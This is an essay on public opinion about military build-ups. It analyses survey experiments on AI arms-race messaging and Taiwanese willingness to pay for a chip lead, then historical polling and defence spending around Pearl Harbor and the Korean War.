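The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, tested arguments against racing as well as for it. For this experiment, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. Every respondent read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars. The researchers then divided them at random into four groups of about 500:

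- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read a call for more American investment and a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who wrote that China was on a path to winning.
- The war-risk group read that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, with a warning from Elon Musk that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
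- The common-humanity group read the same warning about uncontrolled military AI, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a catastrophe or, with proper management, a force for good.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table gives the results, and its last column assigns people who answered "don't know" the average rating of everyone else.

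| Group | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating | Average score on investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 48.5% | 0.61 |
| Nationalism | 47.8% | 45.9% | 0.54 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 50.3% | 0.45 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27 per cent, which is easy to misread. The share of people who agreed fell by just 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent. The 27 per cent matches the relative fall in the average score:

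(0.614 − 0.446) / 0.614 ≈ 0.27

Such a percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5 per cent.

Even this small effect may be a fluke. The experiment compared three messages with the control group on two statements, which makes six tests. If no message had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level would be about 26 per cent. The common-humanity group read the same description of an uncontrolled race but hardly differed from the control group. Perhaps the effect came from Musk's talk of a world war, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the alarm for the common-humanity group.

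The failure of the nationalism message does not necessarily contradict Horowitz, because the two experiments tested different things. Zhang and Dafoe's control group had already read about China's multibillion-dollar investment, so the nationalism group only read a stronger version of the same news. The result suggests that once people know a rival is competing, further appeals to national strength add little. The experiment did not measure how people would have answered without hearing about China at all.

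Support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China. The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy fell in exact proportion as support for the other rose. In the war-risk group, the correlation was −0.12, which is still weak.

Many Americans may want to arm and negotiate at the same time, as their government did with the Soviet Union. Or some respondents may tend to agree with any statement, which would hide a real trade-off that others perceive. Zhang and Dafoe conclude in their chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, that anyone warning of an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the policies. Otherwise, an alarmed public may support military investment and cooperation equally, which gives a government no clear instruction.

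### Fear of AI can go with support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who fear AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

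Support for military AI was tied much more closely to belief in AI's benefits than to concern about its risks. With other attitudes held constant, a person who scored one point higher on a seven-point measure of belief in AI's benefits rated military AI 0.45 points higher. The difference was 0.17 points for hawkishness, meaning a general acceptance of military force, and 0.10 for perceived risks to society from AI. Between people at opposite ends of the scales, the difference is 2.7 points for perceived benefit and 0.6 for perceived risk.

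Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents reason as states do in a security dilemma. If AI is dangerous and other countries are building it, going without it looks reckless. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that people who consider AI important give high scores for both its risks and its uses. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern. It might also explain another surprising result, that people with more confidence in international rules were more favourable to military AI. All respondents received the same information, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

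Objections to autonomous killing affected support only for the use they directly concerned. People who rejected it on principle rated the fully autonomous defence system lower, but their average rating of all six uses was no different from anyone else's. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. A government that kept a human in charge of lethal decisions would probably meet little public resistance to the rest of its military AI.

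### What Taiwanese would pay to stay ahead in chips

People may support a weapon without being willing to pay for it. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, estimated how much people in Taiwan would pay for a technological lead. Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and many Taiwanese think of the industry as a "silicon shield", because countries that depend on the chips have a reason to defend the island.

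National Taiwan University's survey service questioned 2,501 people between 31 May and 20 June 2024. All read about Taiwan's share of chip production and the belief that it deters outside threats. A control group read nothing more, while the others also read that either the United States or China was spending billions to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and that experts thought it could overtake Taiwan in advanced chips as soon as 2029 or 2034. Singer then asked whether they would support limits on chip exports if the cost of living rose by 10 per cent as a result, which is an extra NT$7,000 a month for a household that spends NT$70,000.

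About half of the control group accepted the increase, compared with 59 per cent of those who read about a Chinese challenge. In a model that controls for party and age, reading about the Chinese challenge raised acceptance by 7 to 9 percentage points, depending on which party a person had voted for. Reading about an American challenge had no significant effect.

Loss aversion can't fully explain this, because Taiwan would lose the same lead whichever country overtook it. Singer had considered that the American challenge might alarm people more, since a United States with its own chips would have less reason to defend Taiwan, but the answers gave no sign of that. People seem to react differently because China threatens Taiwan while the United States protects it. Singer's experiment in Britain, planned for about 1,600 adults, fits this reading. He asked whether the government should buy foreign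 surveillance cameras, varying the price and whether the supplier was American or Chinese. He concludes that people think mainly about price when they trade with an ally and about security when they trade with an adversary.

This result seems to conflict with *AI on the Battlefield?*, in which news about allies also changed opinion. The difference may be due to the outcomes each study measured. An ally's example can make a weapon seem more acceptable, but it gives people no reason to accept a higher cost of living.

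The Taiwanese result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Only two-thirds of the people who read about a challenger could name the right country at the end of the survey, which probably weakened the measured effect. When Singer used follow-up questions to sort people by whether they would accept increases of 5, 10 or 15 per cent, the effect of the Chinese challenge fell just short of statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. Reading the news also did not change how much of their income people said they would invest in TSMC, the company that makes the chips. People may be more willing to accept export limits, which would impose a cost on everyone, than to make a personal sacrifice by investing.

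Party loyalty made a much larger difference than the news about China. In the control group, the model predicts that 69 per cent of voters for the governing Democratic Progressive Party would accept the price rise, against 41 per cent of voters for the opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China. Singer argues that the Chinese challenge moved governing-party voters more than others, because the effect was statistically significant only among them. This is weak evidence, because an effect of the same size can miss significance in a smaller group, and Singer does not report a direct test of the difference.

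Sixty-six per cent of people aged 70 or over were willing to pay, compared with 47 per cent of those in their twenties. Pew found a similar age gap in American views on leading in AI. Singer regards Taiwan as an extreme case because it has one dominant strategic industry and a neighbour that claims its territory. The United States has many industries and no such neighbour, so a Chinese advance in AI would probably make Americans less willing to pay than the Taiwanese were.

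### Israelis under missile defence

Singer's fifth chapter covers people in real danger, though it deals with war policy, not AI. During the 2014 war between Israel and Hamas, Israel's Iron Dome system intercepted about 90 per cent of the rockets it tried to stop. Rockets caused roughly one injury for every 50 fired, compared with one for every five in 2008. But people still had to run to shelters when sirens sounded, with 15 to 90 seconds to get there. Gaza had no such protection, and a UN report estimated that 1,462 Palestinian civilians died.

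Singer matched military records of the sirens to a survey of 705 Israelis conducted from 14 to 23 July 2014. The table shows the support the model predicts for an average Jewish Israeli.

| Policy | No sirens | 50 sirens |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ground operation | 57% | 89% |
| Ground operation to topple Hamas | 31% | 56% |
| Immediate ceasefire | 36% | 15% |
| Peace talks with the Palestinian Authority | 67% | 47% |

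These differences are several times larger than the effect of a paragraph about Chinese chips. Approval of the government's performance was high across the country and hardly varied with the number of sirens, so the pattern isn't a local rally effect. Singer attributes it to the fear and revived trauma that sirens cause even when the rocket never lands. If so, a technology that prevents most of an attack's damage may do little to reduce public demand for retaliation.

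The sirens were not randomly assigned, and Singer says the data cannot establish cause. Hamas's rockets were too inaccurate to target towns by their politics, which reduces this problem, and the analysis controls for distance from Gaza and past votes. It cannot rule out an effect from the limited physical damage. Israel also sent in ground troops on 17 July, in the middle of the survey. People interviewed later had generally heard more sirens, but they were also judging an operation already under way, so some of the apparent effect of the sirens could be support for troops in the field.

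### From a hypothetical question to a real crisis

Survey experiments can predict behaviour well when the question closely resembles a real choice. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues showed this in 2015 using secret votes in Swiss towns on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. They asked survey respondents to choose between invented applicants, described as the real ones had been. In the best design, the estimated effects of traits such as country of origin were on average within about 2 percentage points of their effects in the real votes.

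These experiments don't closely match an AI crisis, in which people would not be deciding on the basis of a single paragraph about China. Respondents in an experiment have to read the message, and no one contradicts it. In a real crisis, many people would miss the news, and others would hear a senator call it exaggerated. Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit compared the two situations in 2010, using government announcements about Medicare and immigration. Information that changed attitudes in a survey had no detectable effect on the wider public when the government announced it. Even among people who had seen the news coverage, the effects were smaller than in the survey and sometimes went the other way.

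People also tend to overstate how much they would pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid, and found a median ratio of 1.35 to 1. At that ratio, a Taiwanese respondent who accepted a 10 per cent rise in the cost of living would tolerate about 7.4 per cent. The true gap could be wider, because Singer's respondents did not have to pay anything and many of the goods in those studies were far cheaper than a tenth of a household's spending.

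Other features of experiments make them underestimate how much a crisis would change opinion. A forecast that China may overtake Taiwan by 2034 is much less frightening than an attack, and it comes without weeks of news coverage or a president asking for sacrifice. Control groups may also have absorbed years of reporting about the rivalry, which leaves less room for one more message to make a difference. The errors run in both directions, so nobody can use Gallup's 14 points or Singer's 9 to forecast how far opinion would move.

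The experiments give good reason to expect that a Chinese advance would raise support for military AI, that people would still divide by party over the cost, and that many would still want cooperation. They can't be used to predict how long the change would last, because the researchers measured opinion within minutes of the message. Surveys taken before and after a real event, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, can track opinion for years, but they have no control group that never heard the news.

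## Pearl Harbor and American rearmament, 1940–1942

American rearmament began when Germany defeated France in mid-1940, a year and a half before Japan attacked the US naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Most Americans had already accepted much of the burden of rearmament by the time of the attack, which killed about 2,400 people. The attack is usually credited with turning a reluctant country into a mobilised one, and it did lead to the decision to fight. History News Network's *America's Fierce Quarrel over Entry into World War II* describes Americans as deeply divided for two years and then united "instantaneously". *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists Pearl Harbor among the surprises that led to a major military response and war.

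### The fall of France

In September 1939, when war began in Europe, Gallup found that 63 per cent of Americans thought Germany would sooner or later attack the United States if Germany won the war. But 82 per cent expected Britain and France to win, so the danger seemed remote. The US Army had only about 190,000 soldiers at the time.

Germany invaded France on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. By the start of July only 32 per cent of Americans still expected the Allies to win, while 35 per cent expected Germany and Italy to win. Americans had believed all along that a German victory would put them in danger, and they felt more threatened because it had become likely.

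On 16 May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. On 19 July he signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised an increase of about 70 per cent in the fleet and had passed the House of Representatives with no votes against. In September Congress created the first peacetime draft in American history, which required men aged 21 to 35 to register and those selected to serve for a year. Public support for a year of compulsory service for young men had risen from 39 per cent in September 1939 to 50 per cent in May 1940 and 67 per cent in July.

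Britain was running out of money to buy American weapons by the end of 1940. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let Roosevelt supply the weapons without immediate payment, and Congress soon provided $7 billion, several times what the United States had spent on its own defence in 1939. In February 55 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to pass the bill and 20 per cent did not. Democrats favoured it by 67 to 13 per cent, and Republicans by 41 to 28.

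### What Americans would accept before the attack

Few Americans wanted to enter the war at any point before Pearl Harbor, but from late 1940 most were willing to risk it. The table combines Gallup's polls on the two questions. The May 1940 figure of 36 per cent comes from a Gallup newspaper column, *Voters say* (1941).

| Date | Would enter the war | Would help Britain even at the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
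| October 1939 | 5% | 34% |
| May 1940 | 7% | 36% |
| September 1940 | 17% | 52% |
| January 1941 | 12% | 60% |
| March 1941 | 17% | 67% |
| May 1941 | 21% | 61% |
| November 1941 | 26% | 68% |

The wording of both questions changed over these two years. The first was about sending forces abroad, then about how people would vote in a referendum on war, and in November 1941 about a declaration of war by Congress. The second covered France as well as Britain in 1939, and by November 1941 it was about whether defeating Germany was more important than staying out. These changes are too small to explain a rise from 36 to 60 per cent in eight months, which came after the fall of France and is the largest shift in the table.

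The samples were also weaker than modern ones. Interviewers had to fill quotas but could choose whom to approach, and they interviewed too few women, black Americans and poor people. Berinsky, Powell and Schickler (2012) describe the many difficulties of working with such polls in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*. The polls are a safer guide to trends than to exact levels of opinion.

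Many people also said they would pay more tax or work longer hours for rearmament. In September 1939, 86 per cent wanted a larger army, and 64 per cent of those, or 55 per cent of everyone with an opinion, said they would pay more tax for it. After the invasion of France, about three-quarters said they would pay a special tax to cover another billion dollars of defence spending. By early 1941, 68 per cent were willing to work longer hours at the same hourly rate if it would speed up the defence programme, and the same share wanted the government to freeze prices.

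In a July 1941 poll, respondents said on average that a family of four earning $3,000 should pay $140 in income tax to help fund defence, when the government was proposing $11. For a family earning $100,000 they suggested $24,000, less than half of the proposed $52,738. A few very high answers could have raised the first average, and most families earned less than $3,000, so many respondents were suggesting a tax on people richer than themselves. Still, the public seems to have been more willing than the government to tax the middle class.

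Americans were much less willing to let the army keep its conscripts beyond the year for which they had been drafted in 1940. In July 1941, 50 per cent of the public supported keeping them and 45 per cent wanted to release them. On 12 August the House voted 203 to 202 to extend their service by 18 months. Only 21 Republicans voted in favour, and 65 Democrats voted against. If the bill had failed, the army would have lost most of its trained conscripts, but the draft would have continued, because the 1940 law allowed the government to call up new men until 1945.

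The law also limited conscripts to serving in the Western Hemisphere and American possessions, and in October 1941, 53 per cent of Americans opposed letting the army send them anywhere else. Before Pearl Harbor, then, Americans would accept higher taxes, longer hours and a serious risk of war, but not a declaration of war or sending an army of conscripts overseas.

### What changed after 7 December 1941

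Congress declared war on Japan the next day, by 82 votes to 0 in the Senate and 388 to 1 in the House. In a poll taken from 12 to 17 December, 97 per cent of Americans approved (Gallup 2016). Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December, and Congress declared war on Germany the same day without a dissenting vote. Within a week of the attack, Congress had also removed the limits on where conscripts could serve and extended their service until after the war. Approval of Roosevelt rose from 73 per cent in August 1941 to 84 per cent in January 1942, a fairly small rally effect because he was already popular.

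The jump from 26 to 97 per cent in support for war overstates how far opinion moved, because the first figure is for war with Germany and the second for war with Japan. Americans had been more willing to confront Japan. In October 1941, 64 per cent wanted to stop Japan from becoming more powerful, even at the risk of war, and in late November 52 per cent expected war with Japan in the near future. The two figures also differ because, once Japan had attacked, declaring war was no longer a choice between war and peace.

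Government control of the economy increased much faster after Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 Roosevelt set up the War Production Board, which could direct factories and materials to military use. The car industry, which had built more than three million cars in 1941, made its last civilian ones in February and switched to tanks, aircraft and engines. Rationing began with tyres in January and extended to sugar in May and to petrol nationwide in December. Factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944.

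Defence spending had already started to climb. The next table shows its approximate share of GDP by calendar year, from the US national accounts.

| 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 43% | 37% |

Fewer than four weeks of 1941 came after the attack, so almost all of that year's military spending, 11 per cent of the economy, resulted from earlier decisions. The share had grown about fivefold in a year, from a low base. It nearly tripled in 1942, which added a much bigger burden, another fifth of the economy. Some of that increase would have happened without Pearl Harbor, since factories ordered in 1940 and 1941 were only beginning to produce. The army had also finished a plan for defeating Germany in September 1941, which called for 8.8 million soldiers, close to the number it eventually had. But nobody knows whether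 Congress would have paid for such an army in peacetime.

Answers to Gallup's question about whether arms production was going fast enough suggest a thermostatic response. In March 1941, 53 per cent said it was too slow. By July, as output grew, the share had fallen to 43 per cent, and just after Pearl Harbor it was 45 per cent. The attack must have increased the amount of weaponry people wanted, but they could also see that factories were producing far more than a year earlier.

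### Who paid, and how long it lasted

Almost every household helped pay for the war. In 1940 and 1941 Congress lowered the income at which people owed tax, and the Revenue Act of October 1942 went much further. The number of Americans who owed income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million by 1945. The top rate reached 88 per cent in 1942 and 94 per cent in 1944. Taxes covered less than half the cost of the war, and the government borrowed the rest, much of it from citizens who bought war bonds.

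The war harmed some people far more than others. About 405,000 American service members died in the war. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed the order under which the army forced some 120,000 people of Japanese descent, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast into camps.

Public support for the war lasted longer than a normal rally effect. In a Gallup survey cited by Mystery Pollster (2006), a blog about polling, 73 per cent of respondents would have refused to make peace with Hitler. The survey was taken at the turn of 1945, during the Battle of the Bulge, in which the United States suffered between 70,000 and 80,000 casualties. After the war, defence spending fell to 3.5 per cent of GDP by the 1948 fiscal year, but the practice of deducting income tax from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943, became permanent.

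### Did the public follow events or party leaders?

The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that Pearl Harbor changed opinion much less than Americans remember. His book *In Time of War* (2009) tests whether people in wartime respond to events themselves or to cues from political elites. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* contrasts Mueller's view that support for a war falls as casualties rise with Zaller's model, in which the best-informed people divide by party only when their leaders do.

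Berinsky used original interview records from the 1940s to sort people by whether they supported Roosevelt and by how much they knew. Berinsky judged support by their vote in the 1940 election and, in some polls, their approval of the president. The knowledge questions in one poll covered which country the Greek and Italian armies were fighting in (Albania) and how many years Hitler had been in power. In another, people had to find places such as Iceland and Peru on a map. Berinsky then estimated the probability that each kind of person would choose a given answer, holding factors such as region and economic class constant.

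| Position | Least informed, pro-Roosevelt | Least informed, anti-Roosevelt | Best informed, pro-Roosevelt | Best informed, anti-Roosevelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help England at the risk of war (January 1941) | 31% | 35% | 73% | 44% |
| Refuse a peace that lets Germany keep its conquests (June 1941) | 52% | 56% | 76% | 47% |
| Use the navy to guard ships bound for Britain (June 1941) | 44% | 26% | 67% | 24% |
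| Refuse a peace offer from Hitler (June 1942) | 90% | 89% | 98% | 98% |

In January 1941, among people who knew little about the war, Roosevelt's supporters and opponents were similarly willing to risk war. Among the best informed, supporters were 29 points more willing than opponents. This gap between people who knew the same facts suggests that facts alone did not drive opinion. By June 1942, when leaders of both parties backed the war, the gap had disappeared.

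The June 1941 question on peace terms provides the clearest evidence that knowledge affected Roosevelt's supporters and opponents differently. In January 1941 that difference was not statistically significant. On guarding ships, even the least informed were split, perhaps because the issue was so prominent that even they knew the president's position.

*Too Pacifist in Peace, Too Bellicose in War* offers another explanation, in which ignorance affects opinion directly. It hypothesises that poorly informed people underrate threats in peacetime, then favour more aggressive policies than better-informed people once a crisis comes. The low support for helping England among uninformed Roosevelt supporters fits the claim about peacetime, but Berinsky's 1942 figures do not fit the claim about crises, since the least informed were no more hostile to peace with Hitler than anyone else.

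A bigger problem for Berinsky is that leaders united almost as soon as Japan attacked. The America First Committee, the main group opposed to entering the war, dissolved within days of Pearl Harbor. *Popular Support for Franklin Roosevelt* notes that partisan conflict had never eased much before then. Polls from before and after the attack cannot show whether the public united because leaders did, because Japan had killed Americans, or for both reasons.

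According to its publisher, Berinsky's book shows that Pearl Harbor "merely punctuated" a rise in interventionist feeling that had already taken place. Berinsky attributes the rise to the way political leaders framed the war. This account fits opinion on aid to Britain well. Support for aid had doubled since 1939, and the Republicans' 1940 presidential candidate, Wendell Willkie, had endorsed both aid and the draft. The account is less convincing about sending conscripts overseas, which most people still opposed two months before the attack. The sudden change in opinion after the fall of France is also hard to explain by leaders' framing alone, because the event frightened the leaders too.

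### Did Roosevelt need a pretext?

If most people would risk war but not declare it, a president who wanted to fight would struggle to win their consent. Roosevelt had promised during the 1940 campaign to keep Americans out of foreign wars. In *The Deception Dividend*, Schuessler (2010) argues that Roosevelt welcomed entry into the war by the autumn of 1941 and tried to manufacture events that would cause it. In his theory, leaders who expect a bitter debate over the use of force try to avoid that debate by making the enemy seem responsible for starting the fighting. The historians Charles Beard and Charles Tansill had earlier condemned Roosevelt for the same conduct, according to the scholars' forum H-Diplo/ISSF, but Schuessler thinks such deception can sometimes serve the national interest.

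Much of the evidence comes from the naval conflict in the Atlantic. On 4 September 1941 a German submarine fired at the American destroyer *Greer*. Roosevelt called this piracy and announced that the navy would fire first on German vessels in waters it was protecting. He did not mention that the *Greer* had spent hours tracking the submarine and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which had dropped depth charges on it. Later that month, 62 per cent of Americans approved of shooting at German warships on sight. Roosevelt could have done all this without knowing that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, and historians have found no good evidence that he knew.

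In *Historians and the isolationists*, Rauchway (2025) disputes the idea that Roosevelt dragged an unwilling public into war. Rauchway points out that Americans consistently thought defeating Germany was more important than staying out, even when the poll question mentioned the risk of war. In November 1941, 70 per cent said they would favour war if the country's leaders and military advisers called it the only way to defeat Germany. Respondents thus supported roughly the policy Roosevelt was following.

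That last poll shows that the public was willing to defer to leaders, as Berinsky's account suggests, but Roosevelt could not be sure that Congress would do the same. In November 1941 the House voted by only 212 to 194 to let armed American merchant ships sail to countries at war, although 61 per cent of the public wanted to let them carry arms to Britain. After that vote and the one on the draft, asking Congress to declare war on Germany would have been risky. Schuessler is therefore more persuasive about the political obstacles Roosevelt faced than about public hostility to war.

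Another objection is that Roosevelt did not choose when the war came. History News Network's *How FDR prepared for a war he thought might be inevitable* argues that Japan had decided in July to expand southwards at the risk of war, and that its navy insisted on attacking the United States. Hitler had decided to join if Japan did. The article also says that Roosevelt had told the public that the aim was to defeat the Axis powers, which makes the charge of deception harder to sustain for his policy as a whole than for the *Greer* incident. The political scientist Dan Reiter also challenged Schuessler's account. Reiter argues that democracies tend to win wars because their leaders need public consent to start them. In *FDR, U.S. Entry into World War II, and Selection Effects Theory*, he and Schuessler debated whether American entry into the war fits that theory.

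The Atlantic incidents also failed as pretexts for war. On 31 October 1941 a German submarine sank the destroyer *Reuben James* and killed about 100 American sailors. Less than two weeks later, a Gallup poll found that 63 per cent of respondents still opposed declaring war on Germany.

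## The Korean War and the cost of NSC 68, 1950–1953

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and within a year the American defence budget had grown from about $13 billion to $48 billion. In April, officials from the State and Defense departments had given President Harry Truman a secret report, NSC 68, that called for much larger forces to resist the Soviet Union. Truman had not adopted it and was still preparing to cut spending. In Kingdon's terms, the war opened a policy window for an existing proposal. Historians disagree about whether the war caused the build-up or only sped it up.

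### A plan without a price

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and communists took power in China that October. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the group that wrote it. According to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998), the group considered four options: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, starting a preventive war, or quickly building up military, political and economic strength. It recommended the last.

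Their argument depended on a CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to devastate Britain and do great damage to North America. The American nuclear threat would then no longer be a reliable defence against the much larger Soviet army, so the United States and its allies would need stronger conventional forces. In Nitze and Drew (1994), *NSC-68*, Nitze denied that the group had predicted a war in 1954. The date marked when the danger would become serious if the United States did nothing.

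NSC 68 stated that its programme would be expensive. Its list of measures, reproduced in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War*, includes higher taxes and cuts to other federal spending, but the report gave no total cost. Members of the drafting group had privately discussed a military budget of $35 billion to $50 billion a year, and Nitze's own estimate was $40 billion, about three times the existing level. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told them to leave the figures out, arguing that the government should choose its policy first and deal with the cost separately. Omitting the figures also made the report easier to endorse. Truman said he would not "buy a pig in a poke", and on 12 April he sent the report back for cost estimates.

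Truman set the limit of about $13 billion because he feared deficits and inflation. His budget officials had recommended it, and Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, had promised to keep to it. Johnson's predecessor, James Forrestal, had asked for about $18 billion for the 1950 fiscal year and received $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Why Was the U.S. Unarmed?*. In March 1950, Nitze and Acheson tried to brief Johnson on the review in a meeting that lasted 14 minutes. He accused the State Department of having already drafted a press release announcing that both departments wanted more money.

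Truman's economic advisers reported that the country could afford large new programmes without a serious threat to living standards, though they expected the public to fear higher taxes and government controls. The Budget Bureau objected that NSC 68 relied too heavily on military force and ignored the poverty and unequal landownership that made communism attractive in poor countries.

The public was more willing than President Truman to spend on defence. In a Gallup poll in early 1950, about six in ten Americans wanted a larger defence budget, although their answers didn't commit them to anything. On 4 May, Truman told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller.

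### From $13 billion to $48 billion

Truman sent American forces to Korea within a week of the invasion and asked Congress for more money within a month. The table uses Poole's figures, except the $60.7 billion, which comes from Truman's budget letter of 30 April 1951 (Truman Library, 1951). The American fiscal year then ran from July to June, so the first five requests are all for the year that ended in June 1951.

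| Date of request | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | $13.1 billion | The pre-war budget |
| 24 July 1950 | $10.5 billion | Law on 27 September |
| 4 August 1950 | $1.2 billion, mostly for naval aircraft | Law on 27 September |
| 1 December 1950 | $16.8 billion | Law on 6 January 1951 |
| 5 April 1951 | $6.5 billion | Congress approved $6.4 billion |
| 30 April 1951, for fiscal 1952 | $60.7 billion | Congress approved $61.4 billion |
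| January 1952, for fiscal 1953 | $48.1 billion for the three services | Congress approved $46.2 billion |
| January 1953, for fiscal 1954 | $40.3 billion for the three services | Truman's last request |

In his *Letter to the Speaker Transmitting Supplemental Estimate of Appropriations for Military Assistance* (1950), Truman requested another $4 billion to arm allies, most of it for Western Europe.

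The planned size of the armed forces changed with the news from the front. In September 1950, at the height of the fighting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, proposed a force of 3.3 million people by mid-1952. That month General Douglas MacArthur landed troops behind the North Korean army, which collapsed, and by November the chiefs had cut the goal to 2.8 million. Then 26 Chinese divisions attacked and drove MacArthur's forces out of North Korea. On 14 December Truman approved a goal of 3.2 million and brought forward the deadline for the full build-up from 1954 to mid-1952. The next day he told Americans that the country was in a national emergency.

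Officials had prepared the $16.8 billion request of 1 December before the Chinese attack. Truman said so in his message to Congress (Truman Library, 1950), and warned that the country would now have to raise its targets again.

Factories took a year or more to deliver what the Pentagon ordered, so actual spending rose later than the budgets did. These approximate figures come from the government's historical budget tables.

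| Fiscal year | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 | 1954 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending | $14bn | $24bn | $46bn | $53bn | $49bn | $43bn |
| Share of GDP | 5% | 7% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 10% |

Much of this money had little to do with fighting in Korea. In the April 1951 letter published by the Truman Library, Truman wrote that the main emphasis was on preparing for all-out war. The air force gained most. It had 48 wings (its main combat units) in June 1950. In October 1951, three months after truce talks began, Truman accepted a goal of 143 wings for budget planning.

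Rearmament began to slow well before the war ended. By the end of 1951 the danger of a wider war seemed to have eased, raw materials were short, and the Pentagon had not yet committed $38 billion that Congress had provided. Truman postponed the air force's goal over the objections of the Joint Chiefs. After the armistice of July 1953 spending fell by about a fifth, but it levelled off at three times the pre-war figure in dollars and twice the pre-war share of GDP. After 1945, by contrast, the United States had disarmed rapidly.

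### Taxes, controls and casualties

Congress paid for most of the build-up with taxes. The Revenue Act of 1950 started as a bill to cut taxes on goods, but after the invasion Congress turned it into an increase in income and company taxes worth about $4.5 billion a year. In January 1951 it added a 30 per cent tax on company profits above their pre-war level. The Revenue Act of October 1951 raised about $5.5 billion more, a little over half of what Truman had requested. Between 1949 and 1952 the lowest income tax rate rose from 16.6 to 22.2 per cent, the top rate from 82 to 92 per cent, and the main rate on company profits from 38 to 52 per cent.

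The government borrowed less than $2 billion over the three years to the end of fiscal 1953, while spending more than $120 billion on defence. These figures don't support Nitze's later recollection that the administration had relied heavily on deficit spending. In January 1951, Time's *The Cost of Security* reported an expected deficit of $19.2 billion over two years if taxes stayed as they were. The government instead ran a surplus of more than $4 billion over those two years, because taxes rose, the economy boomed and weapons arrived late. It then ran a deficit in fiscal 1953.

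Households also paid through inflation. Shoppers who remembered wartime shortages rushed to stock up, and consumer prices rose by about 8 per cent between June 1950 and February 1951. The Defense Production Act of September 1950 let the government direct scarce materials to military contractors and control wages and prices, but Truman did not impose a general freeze until late January 1951. Prices rose much more slowly after that. Dwight Eisenhower lifted the controls soon after becoming president in January 1953. The profits tax and the latest income tax increases expired at the end of that year, but the 52 per cent company rate lasted until 1964.

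These taxes probably fell more heavily on the rich than borrowing would have. The War Prevention Initiative notes that the wealthiest Americans' share of national income fell sharply during the Korean War, as it had in both world wars, when the government also relied on direct taxes and bond campaigns. Much else changed during the war, so taxes may explain only part of the fall.

The burden of service was shared much less evenly. About 36,000 Americans died. By April 1951 the government had called up 520,000 reservists, many of them Second World War veterans, whose recall drew angry protests. Koreans suffered far more than anyone else, and most estimates put their deaths at around two million or more.

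### Why support for the war fell

Truman's approval rating rose from 37 per cent in June 1950 to 46 per cent in July, a modest rally effect, but had fallen to 22 per cent by early 1952. Support for the war also fell, from 66 per cent in August 1950 to 39 per cent in December, according to polls cited by History News Network.

John Mueller, who had also identified the rally effect, compared support for the Korean and Vietnam wars in 1971 and found that both followed nearly the same curve:

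S = a − b log₁₀ C

Here S is the percentage of people who support the war, C is the cumulative number of American casualties, and a and b are constants that Mueller estimated from polls. He found that b was about 15, so support fell by about 15 points each time casualties grew tenfold. For example, it would fall that much as casualties rose from 1,000 to 10,000, and by the same amount again only when they reached 100,000. Mueller's explanation, quoted in Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq*, is that reluctant supporters leave early and more committed ones remain.

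The formula fits the general decline in support but not the collapse at the end of 1950. Support fell 27 points between August and December. Under the formula, casualties would have had to multiply about sixtyfold to cause that drop, but they grew less than tenfold. The formula also can't explain a recovery, because total casualties never go down. Yet support rose in 1951 after American forces halted the Chinese offensive, even as deaths passed 20,000.

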